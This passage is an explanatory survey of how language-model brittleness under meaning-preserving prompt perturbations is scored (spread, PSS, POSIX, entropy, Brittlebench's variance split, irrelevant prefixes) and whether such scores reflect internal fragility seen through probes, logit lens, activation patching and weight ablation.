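# Prompt perturbation as a measure of language model brittleness, and whether it tracks internal fragility

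## What do brittleness, prompt perturbation and internal fragility mean?

A prompt perturbation is a change to the text a language model receives that should not alter the task or its correct answer. It can be a typo, a synonym, an extra line break or a page of irrelevant text before the question. Researchers perturb test questions in these ways and measure how much the model's outputs change, which is called prompt sensitivity. Researchers who consider this sensitivity a defect call it brittleness, as in *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026).

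Internal fragility is how easily a model's internal states or weights (the numbers learned in training) stop supporting correct behaviour. Measuring it requires access to those states or weights, while anyone who can send the model a prompt can measure prompt sensitivity. It is therefore tempting to infer internal fragility from prompt sensitivity.

### From prompt to answer

In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) asked two models, "This object is white. What color is this object?" The options were (A) white, (B) grey, (C) black and (D) brown. The prompt ended with the word "Answer:" and an opening bracket, so the model should continue with the letter A.

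The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, "strawberry" may become "str", "aw" and "berry" (*Deflating Deflationism*, 2025). *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) describes the remaining steps. An embedding layer turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a code for its position. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and in each layer a mechanism called attention lets every position use information from the positions to its left. A token's list after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. To produce the answer, an output layer converts the last token's final hidden state into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities.

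For a multiple-choice question, only the logits of the four letters matter. Suppose they are 9.0 for A, 6.5 for B, 5.0 for C and 4.0 for D. The model answers A, which has about 90% of the probability the four letters share. The margin is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the wrong ones, so if A is correct, the margin is 9.0 − 6.5 = 2.5. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and treats the margin as a reserve, with a correct answer becoming incorrect when a perturbation pushes the margin below zero. The paper adds that the margin is not an independent measure of how well the model understands the question.

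A model's preference for one answer letter forms partway through its layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the output layer to the hidden state after every layer, a technique called the logit lens, and ranked the answer letters each time. In four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the ranking fluctuated through the early layers, with accuracy near the 25% expected from random guessing, and then settled abruptly. For Llama-3.1-8B, it settled at layer 18 of 32 on three of the four datasets. For Qwen3-4B on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25.

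However, choosing an option and choosing its letter are separate steps. Wong and colleagues could read the position of the winning option from hidden states just after the last option, but could read its letter only later, close to the answer. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) had earlier traced the letter to attention in a few middle layers and found that later layers raised its probability. A model can therefore give the wrong letter because it misjudged the colour, or because it judged the colour correctly and attached the wrong letter, and a count of flips does not distinguish the two.

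### The same question, perturbed

| Perturbation | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Typo | "This object is white. What colr is this object?" |
| Paraphrase | "This object is white. Which color does it have?" |
| Layout | The original words, with the options on one line and "A." in place of "(A)" |
| Prefix | A run of made-up words, then the original question |

Romanou and colleagues accept a change as meaning-preserving if it neither alters the expected answer nor removes information needed to reach it. The changes in all four rows meet this criterion, but they affect the model's input differently. The typo may break a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments, while the layout change leaves the words intact and alters the symbols around them.

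A prefix perturbation adds text before the question and leaves the question unchanged. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) build the prefix from random lowercase strings of three to eight letters, discarding any that are too common in English and joining the rest with spaces. Their standard prefix is 10,000 tokens long and is a separate message before the question. The model can then attend to thousands of meaningless tokens as it processes each token of the question.

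Any of these changes moves the hidden states, and the difference between the original and the perturbed hidden state is called the displacement. The two prompts may differ in length, so their tokens may not line up. Hu and colleagues therefore compare hidden states at the final token, just before the answer, and measure the length of the displacement. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) instead averages the hidden states over each prompt's tokens and measures the angle between the two averages, which ignores any difference in the averages' lengths. Neither measure isolates damage. Liu and Chu point out that the subtraction captures differences in expressive style as well as meaning, so a model that handled every paraphrase perfectly could still show some displacement.

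### Three kinds of internal fragility

One kind of internal fragility is the loss of separation between true and false statements in a model's hidden states. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this loss causes brittle answers. Researchers usually measure the separation with a probe, a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a property such as truth. A linear probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. Its score is often the AUC, the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. A high score means that the probe can read the information from the hidden state, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

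Studies of this kind also need to measure how unusual a perturbed sentence is, and they can use perplexity to do so. The model assigns a probability to each token given the tokens before it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average negative logarithm of those probabilities. If every token had probability 1/8, the perplexity would be 8. Unexpected text has higher perplexity, and Haller and colleagues use perplexity as a proxy for how little a sentence resembles the training data.

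Internal fragility can also mean that a displacement carries through to the answer. Whether it does depends on the displacement's direction as well as its size. Hu and colleagues observe that two rewrites can both cause large displacements while only one changes the answer. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and the margin of 2.5 rises and falls one for one with the first number and does not depend on the second. A displacement of (0, 5) leaves the margin at 2.5, while a shorter displacement of (−3, 0) brings it to −0.5 and flips the answer. Real hidden states have thousands of numbers and the dependence is more complicated, but the same geometry applies to small displacements.

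To find out which hidden states matter to the answer, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on the original prompt and store its hidden states, run it on the perturbed prompt, and then repeat the perturbed run with one stored state copied in. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) gives the usual measure of success:

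recovery = (patched − perturbed) / (original − perturbed)

Each term is a difference in score between the two competing answers. If the original run gives 2.5, the perturbed run −0.3 and the patched run 1.8, recovery is 2.1/2.8, or 75%. A probe cannot supply this causal evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several hazards of patching, including that the copied state may put the model into a condition that no real prompt produces and that several mechanisms may support the same behaviour.

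A third kind of fragility lies in the weights and can be exposed without changing the prompt. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, set a handful of the 7 billion weights in OLMo-7B to zero. Perplexity on ordinary text rose from 9.59 to 42,024. Accuracy on a set of school science questions fell much less, from 73.3% to 60.5%, so how fragile the model appears depends on the measure. The location of the weights also matters, because removing weights chosen only for their large size from five other models had no measurable effect.

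Some measures, such as the influence score defined in *Breach in the Shield* (2025), apply to either inputs or weights. For the weights alone, the paper averages the score over many inputs. The input and weight scores need not agree, because a model could be stable under one kind of change and fragile under the other.

### From changed answers to weak representations

The inference from prompt sensitivity to internal fragility runs as follows.

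1. A perturbation that preserves the meaning of a prompt changes the model's outputs.
2. So the outputs depend on surface form as well as on meaning.
3. So the model's internal representation of the meaning is weak.

The step from 1 to 2 is safe if the perturbation preserved the meaning and rerunning the original prompt would not have changed the outputs. The step from 2 to 3 needs the extra premise that a sound representation would have produced steady outputs. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025), a study of how models compare entities, comes close to stating this premise with its view that a perfect world model would behave identically under logically equivalent phrasings.

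Kunievsky and Evans (2026) base a measurement on this idea in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*. A model has the property they measure if prompts with the same intent produce the same distribution of responses and prompts with different intents produce different ones. They called this property a world model in the 2025 version of the study. In the later version, they call it intent comprehension and connect it to world models in a remark. The responses don't have to be correct. A model that knew only the economy of 2020 could give the same outdated answer about 2023 under every phrasing and still count as consistent.

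One study divides the variation in a model's responses into three shares that add up to one. Intent sensitivity is the share that comes from changes in what the user wants, and articulation sensitivity is the share that comes from changes in phrasing while the intent stays fixed. The remainder, called model uncertainty, includes variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. The researchers asked the models for numerical estimates in areas such as travel and personal finance. Each task had 12 intents, which differed in a value such as a person's income, and 10 paraphrases, made by translating the text through several languages and back into English. Five Llama and Gemma models gave about 1.77 million responses.

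Changes of intent explained roughly 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. Kunievsky and Evans take the larger share as a sign of "more coherent internal representations", although their method uses only responses and examines no hidden states. The ratio of intent sensitivity to intent plus articulation sensitivity can mislead, and in their results the two smallest models scored highest on it. For example, a hypothetical model with shares of 0.20 for intent and 0.02 for articulation has a ratio of 0.91, while one with shares of 0.50 and 0.15 has a ratio of 0.77. The first model scores higher mainly because its responses depend little on either intent or articulation. Kunievsky and Evans therefore combine the ratio with intent sensitivity in a harmonic mean, which gives 0.33 and 0.61 and reverses the order. The combined score describes behaviour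 better but still doesn't test the claim about internal representations.

The main objection to step 3 draws on Noam Chomsky's distinction in linguistics between competence (an underlying capacity) and performance (what a system does on a particular occasion). *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that evaluations often confuse the two and take bad performance as proof that competence is missing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt format and tokenization among the possible causes of a gap between them; a model that cannot answer in the required format may still assign a higher probability to the right completion than to a wrong one. *Deflating Deflationism* compares models' trouble with the letters in "strawberry" to a limit of perception, because a model receives fragments of text and has no direct access to letters.

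*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) similarly interprets answers that change under paraphrase as a sign that the model has knowledge it fails to access reliably. But a correct answer under at least one phrasing is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that guessed independently on ten phrasings of a four-option question would get at least one right 94% of the time.

Examining a model's internal states gives better evidence. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examined Llama-3.2-3B as it counted repeated tokens under five phrasings of the instruction. The correct count was 10. The logit lens showed 10 on entry to layer 26 under both the original phrasing and a "how many" phrasing, but the model answered 14 to the original and 10 to the "how many" version. Under a phrasing built on "tally", the logit lens showed 8 at the same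 point, but the model answered 10. This is one small model on one task, and the logit lens shows only the leading digit string at one point, but the result is enough to refute step 3 as a general rule.

Conversely, steady outputs don't guarantee sound internals, because a large margin can absorb a harmful displacement without the output flipping. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) describes a small network that draws a picture of a skull by taking each pixel's coordinates and returning its colour. The network gets every pixel right, but small changes to its weights reveal that it represents the skull's two symmetrical halves by separate, entangled pathways. The paper leaves open whether large language models resemble this network.

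### Across questions, layers and models

The claim that prompt sensitivity "tracks" internal fragility can mean three things. Across questions, it means that within one model, the answers that flip are those to questions with more fragile internal states. Across layers, it means that two measurements point to the same parts of the network, for instance that the layers with the largest displacement are also those where patching restores the answer. Across models, it means that models with higher flip rates have more fragile internals.

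A link that holds across questions within a model can vanish or reverse when models are compared with each other. Suppose that in each of two models, the questions with small margins are the ones that flip. The first model's margins average 5, and perturbations lower them by 6 on average. The second model's margins average 2, and perturbations lower them by 1. The first model will then tend to flip more often despite its larger margins, so margin predicts flips within each model but ranks the two models in the wrong order. Displacement might also peak at the same layer for every question, including those that never flip, in which case the location of the peak would not help identify which answers are at risk.

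A question's fragility in one model does not predict its fragility in another. When Zhang and colleagues compared how a meaningless prefix changed performance on each question of MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, the average correlation between pairs of models was 0.00. Comparisons across models also tend to include few models. Kunievsky and Evans compared five, from two families with different training methods, and they describe the association they found between model size and intent sensitivity as descriptive rather than causal.

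## How is brittleness scored when a prompt is reworded or reformatted?

To score brittleness, researchers give a model several versions of each test question and record the results in a grid, with one row per question and one column per version. Scores differ in what each cell contains (an answer, a mark of right or wrong, or a probability) and in how the grid is reduced to one number. Two scores computed from the same grid can rank the same models in opposite orders, so the choice of score matters for any comparison with a model's internals.

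### The gap between the best and worst formats

A simple approach is to compute the accuracy in each column and subtract the lowest from the highest. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, called the result the performance spread:

spread = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

FormatSpread estimates the spread in a model's accuracy between the best and worst prompt formats, which shows how much an arbitrary choice of format could have mattered. It generates formats from a set of rules that vary separators, spacing, capitals and option labels without changing the wording. Because testing hundreds of formats on every question takes a lot of computation, the tool keeps a running estimate of each format's accuracy and uses most of its evaluations on the formats that look best, then on those that look worst. With 320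 formats and 51,200 evaluations, the estimated spread was within 1 percentage point of the true one. Dividing the same number of evaluations equally among the formats gave an error of about 4 points.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. They cover Llama 2, Falcon and GPT-3.5 models on 53 tasks, with ten formats per task. The median spread was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76. In one task, the model sorted passages into four types of stereotype, and removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the format with colons must have pushed the model towards wrong labels.

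Changing the format also sometimes changed which model scored higher. When either Llama-2-13B or Llama-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it lost by at least 2 points under another.

Sclar and colleagues also found that a classifier could tell which of ten formats a prompt used from Llama-2-7B's final hidden state, with at least 98% accuracy on all 31 tasks examined. When they gave the classifier only the hidden state's two main directions of variation, its accuracy correlated with the spread at 0.42 with one worked example in the prompt and 0.56 with five. This is a moderate correlation across tasks in one model, and it does not show which questions flip.

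The spread can grow but never shrink as researchers test more formats, so two spreads are comparable only if they come from the same number of formats. Going from 10 formats to 20 would raise the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) uses the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts, which depends less on the highest and lowest scores. It also ranks the models under each prompt and averages the Spearman correlation (a measure of agreement between two rankings, where 1 means identical order) over all pairs of prompts. This average measures how stable a leaderboard is, so it can't be used to score the brittleness of a single model.

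### Flips that cancel out

Accuracy can be the same under every prompt even when a model's answers to individual questions flip between right and wrong. Suppose a model answers four questions under four prompts, and we write each question's results as four digits, one per prompt, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the results are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111, accuracy is 75% under every prompt and the spread is zero, but the model gets each question wrong under one prompt.

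Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, proposed PromptSensiScore (PSS) to catch such cases. For each question, it takes every pair of prompts, finds the absolute difference between the two results and averages these differences:

PSS of a question = sum of |Y(prompt i) − Y(prompt j)| over all pairs / number of pairs

Here Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a quality grade between 0 and 1 for an open-ended answer. The model's score is the average over questions. When answers are marked right or wrong, PSS is the chance that the model answers a question correctly under one of two randomly chosen prompts and incorrectly under the other. The model with zero spread has a PSS of 0.5.

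In 2024, Zhuo and colleagues tested eight open models on four datasets with 12 prompts each. Llama-3-70B-Instruct had the lowest average PSS, but the Qwen1.5 models had similar scores despite large differences in size. Models that gave the correct answer a higher probability also tended to have lower PSS, which fits the idea that a larger margin makes an answer less likely to change when the prompt does.

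For someone who has to rely on a model, the worst case may matter more than the average. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, took the lowest result for each request across the original wording and ten paraphrases, then averaged these minimums:

worst-prompt performance = average over requests of the lowest result under any wording

For right-or-wrong questions, worst-case accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly under every prompt. One study used open-ended requests, so it instead scored each response by the estimated chance that a judge model would prefer it to one from GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-70B-chat averaged 29% over all wordings, 55% with the best wording for each request and 9% with the worst.

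The worst wording for one model was rarely the worst for the others, and models from different families had trouble with different requests. Cao and colleagues tried to predict the worst wording from the prompt's perplexity and from the model's hidden states, but neither worked well. This is early evidence against a simple link between internal states and prompt sensitivity, although they were predicting the worst wording of a request rather than which questions are fragile.

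### Scores that do not require the correct answer

If answers are marked only right or wrong, a model that gives the same wrong answer under every prompt gets the same row of zeros as one that gives a different wrong answer each time, even though only the first is consistent. Distinguishing them requires a score that uses the answers themselves.

*How are Prompts Different in Terms of Sensitivity?* (Lu, Schuff and Gurevych, 2023) measures sensitivity as the share of answers that differ from the most common one. If a model answers A, A, A, B and C to five versions of a question, its sensitivity is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The measure doesn't require an answer key, but it gives the same score whether the minority answers agree with each other or are all different.

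Entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread over the options, makes this distinction. Errica, Siracusano and colleagues (2024), in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, a study that appeared in its conference version in 2025, let p(c) be the share of rephrasings under which a model assigns a text to class c, with C classes in all:

sensitivity = −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C

The score is 0 if every rephrasing gives the same class and 1 if the answers are spread evenly across all classes. With three classes, an even split between two of them gives ln 2 / ln 3, or about 0.63.

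Their second score, consistency, compares two texts that belong to the same class. If p and q are the distributions of answers for the two texts,

consistency = 1 − ½ Σ |p(c) − q(c)|

Consistency is 1 when the distributions are identical, even if both are wrong. The two scores are meant to help a developer find the cause of a problem. High sensitivity with high consistency suggests that rephrasing causes similar mistakes throughout a class, so a better prompt might fix them. Low consistency means the mistakes vary from text to text, and the cause may be the model itself.

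In one example from Errica and colleagues, Llama 3 had to sort questions by the type of answer they called for. Its ten most sensitive questions all asked for dates, such as when the Hindenburg crashed. The answer key put dates in the class "Number", but the prompt didn't mention this. When they added a sentence saying so, the sensitivity of the Hindenburg question fell from 0.67 to 0.08, and the number of correct answers rose from 17 to 29 out of 30. The high score had exposed an ambiguity in the task, which they removed without changing the model's weights.

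Even identical answers can conceal a change in probability. POSIX, from Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, measures how much the probability of a response changes when one prompt replaces another. A model receives N prompts with the same intent, x₁ to x_N, and gives responses y₁ to y_N. If Lⱼ is the number of tokens in response yⱼ, the score for this set of prompts is

ψ = 1/(N(N − 1)) × Σᵢ Σⱼ (1/Lⱼ) × |ln P(yⱼ | xᵢ) − ln P(yⱼ | xⱼ)|

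POSIX is the average of ψ over all the sets. Suppose a model answers two prompts with the single token A, with probability 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. The answer is the same, but ψ is ln(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41. Dividing by Lⱼ makes long and short responses comparable. POSIX therefore works for open-ended writing, where two responses rarely match word for word, but it requires the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

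Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, propose a score that is also meant to explain the output. They mask every possible combination of the words in a question and its options, and record the log-odds of the correct answer each time. They then calculate how much each group of words contributes beyond what its parts contribute. If the log-odds are 0 with both "green" and "hand" masked, 0.2 with only "green" visible, 0.1 with only "hand" visible and 1.0 with both visible, the interaction of the pair is 1.0 − 0.2 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.7.

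Interaction-based Prompt Sensitivity (IPS) measures how much the larger interactions change between two templates. For an interaction with values I and I′, after scaling, the change is

|I − I′| / ((|I| + |I′|) / 2)

and IPS averages this over interactions, pairs of templates and questions. In the cases that Qin and colleagues plotted, 60–80% of the larger interactions were unstable even though the answer stayed the same.

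They interpret this as instability in the model's internal logic, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The calculation uses only outputs, and any function of masked words can be decomposed exactly in this form, however it works internally. Their better evidence is that a few interactions account for most of the output. The formula also gives every change of sign the maximum value of 2, even when a small positive interaction becomes slightly negative. IPS can reveal changes that a count of flips misses, but it does not examine hidden states.

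### Brittlebench

The broadest of these tests is Brittlebench. In its October 2026 version, Romanou and colleagues apply 15 perturbations in four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted stop words (such as "of" and "to"), extra spaces, and split or merged words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text. It is far shorter than the irrelevant prefixes of thousands of tokens that other researchers use.
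- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing uses GPT-4o to reword the question with different vocabulary, different syntax or no set rule.

Some of these perturbations change the prompt more than you might expect from their names. The default typo setting, for instance, alters each word with 50% probability.

Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice tests: MMLU (general knowledge), ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA (logic) and GPQA (graduate-level science). The other two are GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The main models are GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

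To check that the questions remained answerable, Romanou and colleagues focused on the four riskiest perturbations: typos, deleted stop words, merged words and split words. They used GPT-5 to check 2,400 perturbed questions, and it classified five as having lost crucial information. Three human experts labelled a smaller sample, and GPT-5's labels matched theirs 94% of the time. The failures involved details such as a split in the phrase "greater than". For paraphrases, about 98% of human ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

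The table gives average accuracy on the six multiple-choice tests without worked examples, followed by the percentage-point drop under the most harmful perturbation in each group.

| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
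| Qwen3-8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes hurt every model by a similar amount, while the effect of padding varies widely. An earlier version of the study gave a maximum drop of 12%, and the current one gives about 21%. The larger figure comes from Llama-3.1-8B, which lost half its accuracy when quotation marks surrounded the text. The results also include a drop larger than this stated maximum. With worked examples in the prompt, quotation marks lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 27 points, from 76.7% to 49.4%.

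Small differences in the table don't justify ranking one model above another. Resampling the six tests gives a 95% interval of 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5's word-level drop and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude's. The word-level group has six perturbations and each of the other groups has three, so it has more chances to produce a bad worst case. The scoring program accepts only an answer inside a particular tag, so some of the drop may reflect broken formatting.

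Scores on the two open-ended tests, HumanEval and GSM8K, dropped in different ways. Word-level changes reduced Qwen3-32B's score on HumanEval from 37.2% to 0.9%, largely because models copied the broken words into their code, where a stray space in a variable name stops the program from running. On GSM8K, padding lowered the same model's score from 65.1% to 20.5% without an obvious cause. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 4.5 points from padding on GSM8K and gained 11.8 from augmentation.

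Combining perturbations usually lowered performance further. On MMLU, some pairs reduced Qwen3-8B's performance by as much as 45%, and the result depended on which perturbation came first.

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This count includes swaps between models with nearly equal scores, so it doesn't show how much the rankings changed. When prompts contained no worked examples, the average Spearman correlation between the original and perturbed rankings was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.67 for quotation marks, and 0.63 for line breaks.

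Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, only slightly reduced the accuracy lost to perturbation. Romanou and colleagues tested it with Claude Opus 4.5 on typos, deleted stop words and extra spaces. Accuracy fell by 2.79 points without it (from 92.00% to 89.21%) and by 2.38 points with it (from 93.02% to 90.64%). The perturbations also lowered the quality of the written reasoning, as scored by GPT-5, which may explain the small benefit.

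### Splitting the variance

Brittlebench also measures how much of the variation in correctness comes from the prompt and how much from some questions being harder than others. Let Y be 1 or 0 in each cell of the grid, pᵢ the share of prompts under which the model gets question i right, and p its overall accuracy. Then

Y − p = (Y − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − p)

Square both sides and average over the whole grid. The left side becomes the total variance. On the right, the cross term 2(Y − pᵢ)(pᵢ − p) disappears, because pᵢ − p is constant within a row and the deviations Y − pᵢ add up to zero. Since Y is always 0 or 1, the variance within a row is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and the total variance is p(1 − p). This leaves

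p(1 − p) = average of (pᵢ − p)² + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is the item part, which is large when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. The second is the prompt part, which is zero if no question flips. The brittleness score is the prompt part divided by the total. For a model tested on several benchmarks, Romanou and colleagues sum the prompt parts and the totals separately across benchmarks, then divide the first sum by the second.

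A full decomposition has a third term for variation between repeated runs of the same prompt. Brittlebench runs each prompt only once, so its prompt term includes this variation and is an upper bound on the effect of the perturbations.

Two models each answer four questions under four prompts. Model A's results, with one row per question and 1 for a correct answer, are 1111, 1110, 1000 and 0000, so its values of pᵢ are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. Its accuracy is 0.5, so its total variance is 0.25. The prompt part is (0 + 0.1875 + 0.1875 + 0)/4 ≈ 0.094, which is a 0.375 share of the total variance.

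Model B's rows are 1111, 1111, 1111 and 1110, so its accuracy is 0.9375 and its total variance is only 0.059. The prompt part of that variance is 0.1875/4 = 0.047, half that of model A, but it makes up 0.80 of the total.

Model B is more accurate and flips less, but by its share it looks more than twice as brittle. This is because it gets almost everything right, which leaves little variation for differences in difficulty to explain. The table also includes model C, whose rows are 1110, 1101, 1011 and 0111 from the earlier example.

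| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Best-to-worst spread | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Worst-prompt accuracy | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| PSS | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| Prompt part of variance | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.188 |
| Prompt share of variance | 0.375 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Model C is the steadiest and A the least steady by spread, but share reverses that order. B does best on both PSS and worst-prompt accuracy. When answers are marked right or wrong, PSS equals the prompt part multiplied by 2n/(n − 1), where n is the number of prompts, so the two measures always order models the same way if n is the same for every model.

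The share compares how often two answers to the same question differ in correctness with how often two answers from anywhere in the grid do. When the share is high, knowing which question the model was asked is little help in predicting whether it answered correctly. Romanou and colleagues consider the share comparable across models that face the same perturbations, but the example shows that the models also need similar accuracy. Otherwise, it is better to compare the prompt part or PSS and report accuracy alongside it.

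In Brittlebench, the prompt share was roughly half for most open-weight models and somewhat more than a quarter for the two commercial ones. This lower share means that more of the commercial models' errors recurred on the same questions whatever the prompt. The prompt share exceeded half on MMLU and GPQA, while difficulty was the larger source of variation on TruthfulQA, LogiQA, MathQA and ARC. Romanou and colleagues suggest that models have become similarly competent on MMLU and GPQA, so the remaining variation comes mainly from surface form. A high prompt share on these two tests is therefore compatible with better knowledge of their content.

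### New words and new sentence structures

Brittlebench found that paraphrases did little harm to most models, but *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) found large effects from synonyms. The study tested 23 models on MMLU, SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) and AMEGA (open-ended clinical questions). It used Llama-3.3-70B to make two versions of each test. The lexical version replaced words with synonyms, and the syntactic version kept the vocabulary but rearranged sentences, for example from active to passive.

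On MMLU, replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, compared with 1.6 for changing the syntax. The gap was smaller on SQuAD, where a measure of word overlap with the correct answer fell by 3.4 points with synonyms and 2.7 with new syntax. On AMEGA, the drops were 1.3 and 0.5 points out of 50, respectively.

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on an abstract grasp of grammar. One of their examples suggests another explanation for part of the effect. The correct answer to a question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow is "Hierarchy of needs", the name of his theory. The lexical version changes this to "Ladder of necessities", which has a similar everyday meaning but is not the name a student would have learned.

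This may also help explain the conflict with Brittlebench. Llama-3.3-70B lost 9.3 points on MMLU with synonyms in the study by Kostić and colleagues, but only 0.8 points under lexical paraphrasing across Brittlebench's six multiple-choice tests. Brittlebench paraphrases the question, whereas the synonym test also rewrites the answer options. The benchmarks also differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it shows how much a model's measured sensitivity to synonyms depends on the test.

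Rankings on MMLU barely changed. Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.98 for synonym changes and 0.99 for syntax changes. A tau of 0.98 means that only two or three of the 253 pairs among the 23 models reversed. For syntax changes on SQuAD and AMEGA, tau was 0.87, or about 16 reversed pairs. The models' MMLU scores ranged from 13% to 86%, so a similar drop for most of them left the ranking largely intact. Brittlebench had only six models, and their scores were often closer together.

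Larger models lost more accuracy on MMLU when synonyms were substituted, with a correlation of 0.84 between log size and the drop. On the other two tests, the correlation was negative. The MMLU result is largely due to a few small models that had little accuracy to lose, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which scored 25.7% on the original questions and fell by 0.9 points. The 18 models that scored above 60% all dropped by between 7.6 and 10.2 points.

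### Do the scores rank models alike?

Different measures of brittleness often disagree. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-1.1-7B had the second-best worst-prompt performance of seven models but the largest standard deviation. Ranking all seven by the two measures gives a Spearman correlation of −0.39. Errica and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between sensitivity and consistency after they excluded cases with sensitivity near zero.

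Even on a single score, models can rank differently under different perturbations. On MMLU, Mistral-7B had the lowest POSIX of eight models for spelling errors and for paraphrases, but only the fifth lowest for template changes. In the Brittlebench table, GPT-5 lost the least from padding and the most from paraphrasing. Across the table's eight models, the Spearman correlation between these two drops is −0.48. With so few models, this correlation is imprecise, but it doesn't support the idea that brittleness is a single trait that any test would reveal.

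This may be why findings differ on what makes models steadier. Larger models had lower IPS in the comparisons by Qin and colleagues, but Chatterjee and colleagues found that size did not necessarily lower POSIX. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, reduced IPS in the first study, but in the second, OLMo-7B's POSIX for spelling errors on MMLU rose from 0.20 to 0.53 after tuning.

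Studies agree more that worked examples in the prompt help, since adding them lowered PSS, POSIX and IPS. In Brittlebench, however, adding worked examples increased the harm that quotation marks did to Qwen3-8B from 16.5 points to 27.3.

These scores are hard to link to a model's internals because they also vary with accuracy. Lu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.88 between sensitivity and accuracy across models and prompts when they sampled answers at random from the most likely tokens, and −0.55 when the models always chose the most likely token. If less accurate models also have less orderly hidden states, prompt sensitivity will appear to track internal fragility across models even if neither affects the other. A convincing comparison would have to find the link even among models of similar accuracy.

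## What happens when irrelevant text is placed before the question?

A paraphrase can accidentally change a question's meaning, as happened with Maslow's "Hierarchy of needs". A prefix perturbation avoids this problem because it leaves the question and its answer options unchanged. If adding random letters before an arithmetic question changes a model's answer, a change in the question's wording can't be the cause.

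### What a prefix still changes

A prefix makes the input longer and moves every token of the question to a later position. With the standard 10,000-token prefix that Zhang and colleagues use, a question that started near the beginning now starts after position 10,000, so the model processes it with different position encodings.

The prefix also takes some of the model's attention. At each step, attention gives every visible token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to one. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, writes the share of the text that contains the answer as

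a\* = exp(s\*) / (exp(s\*) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s\* is the score of that text and sⱼ are the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose s\* is 8. Ten thousand filler tokens with a score of −2 each would reduce the share from 1 to 0.69. Ten tokens with a score of 7.5 would reduce it to 0.14. A few tokens that resemble the answer can therefore do more harm than thousands that don't.

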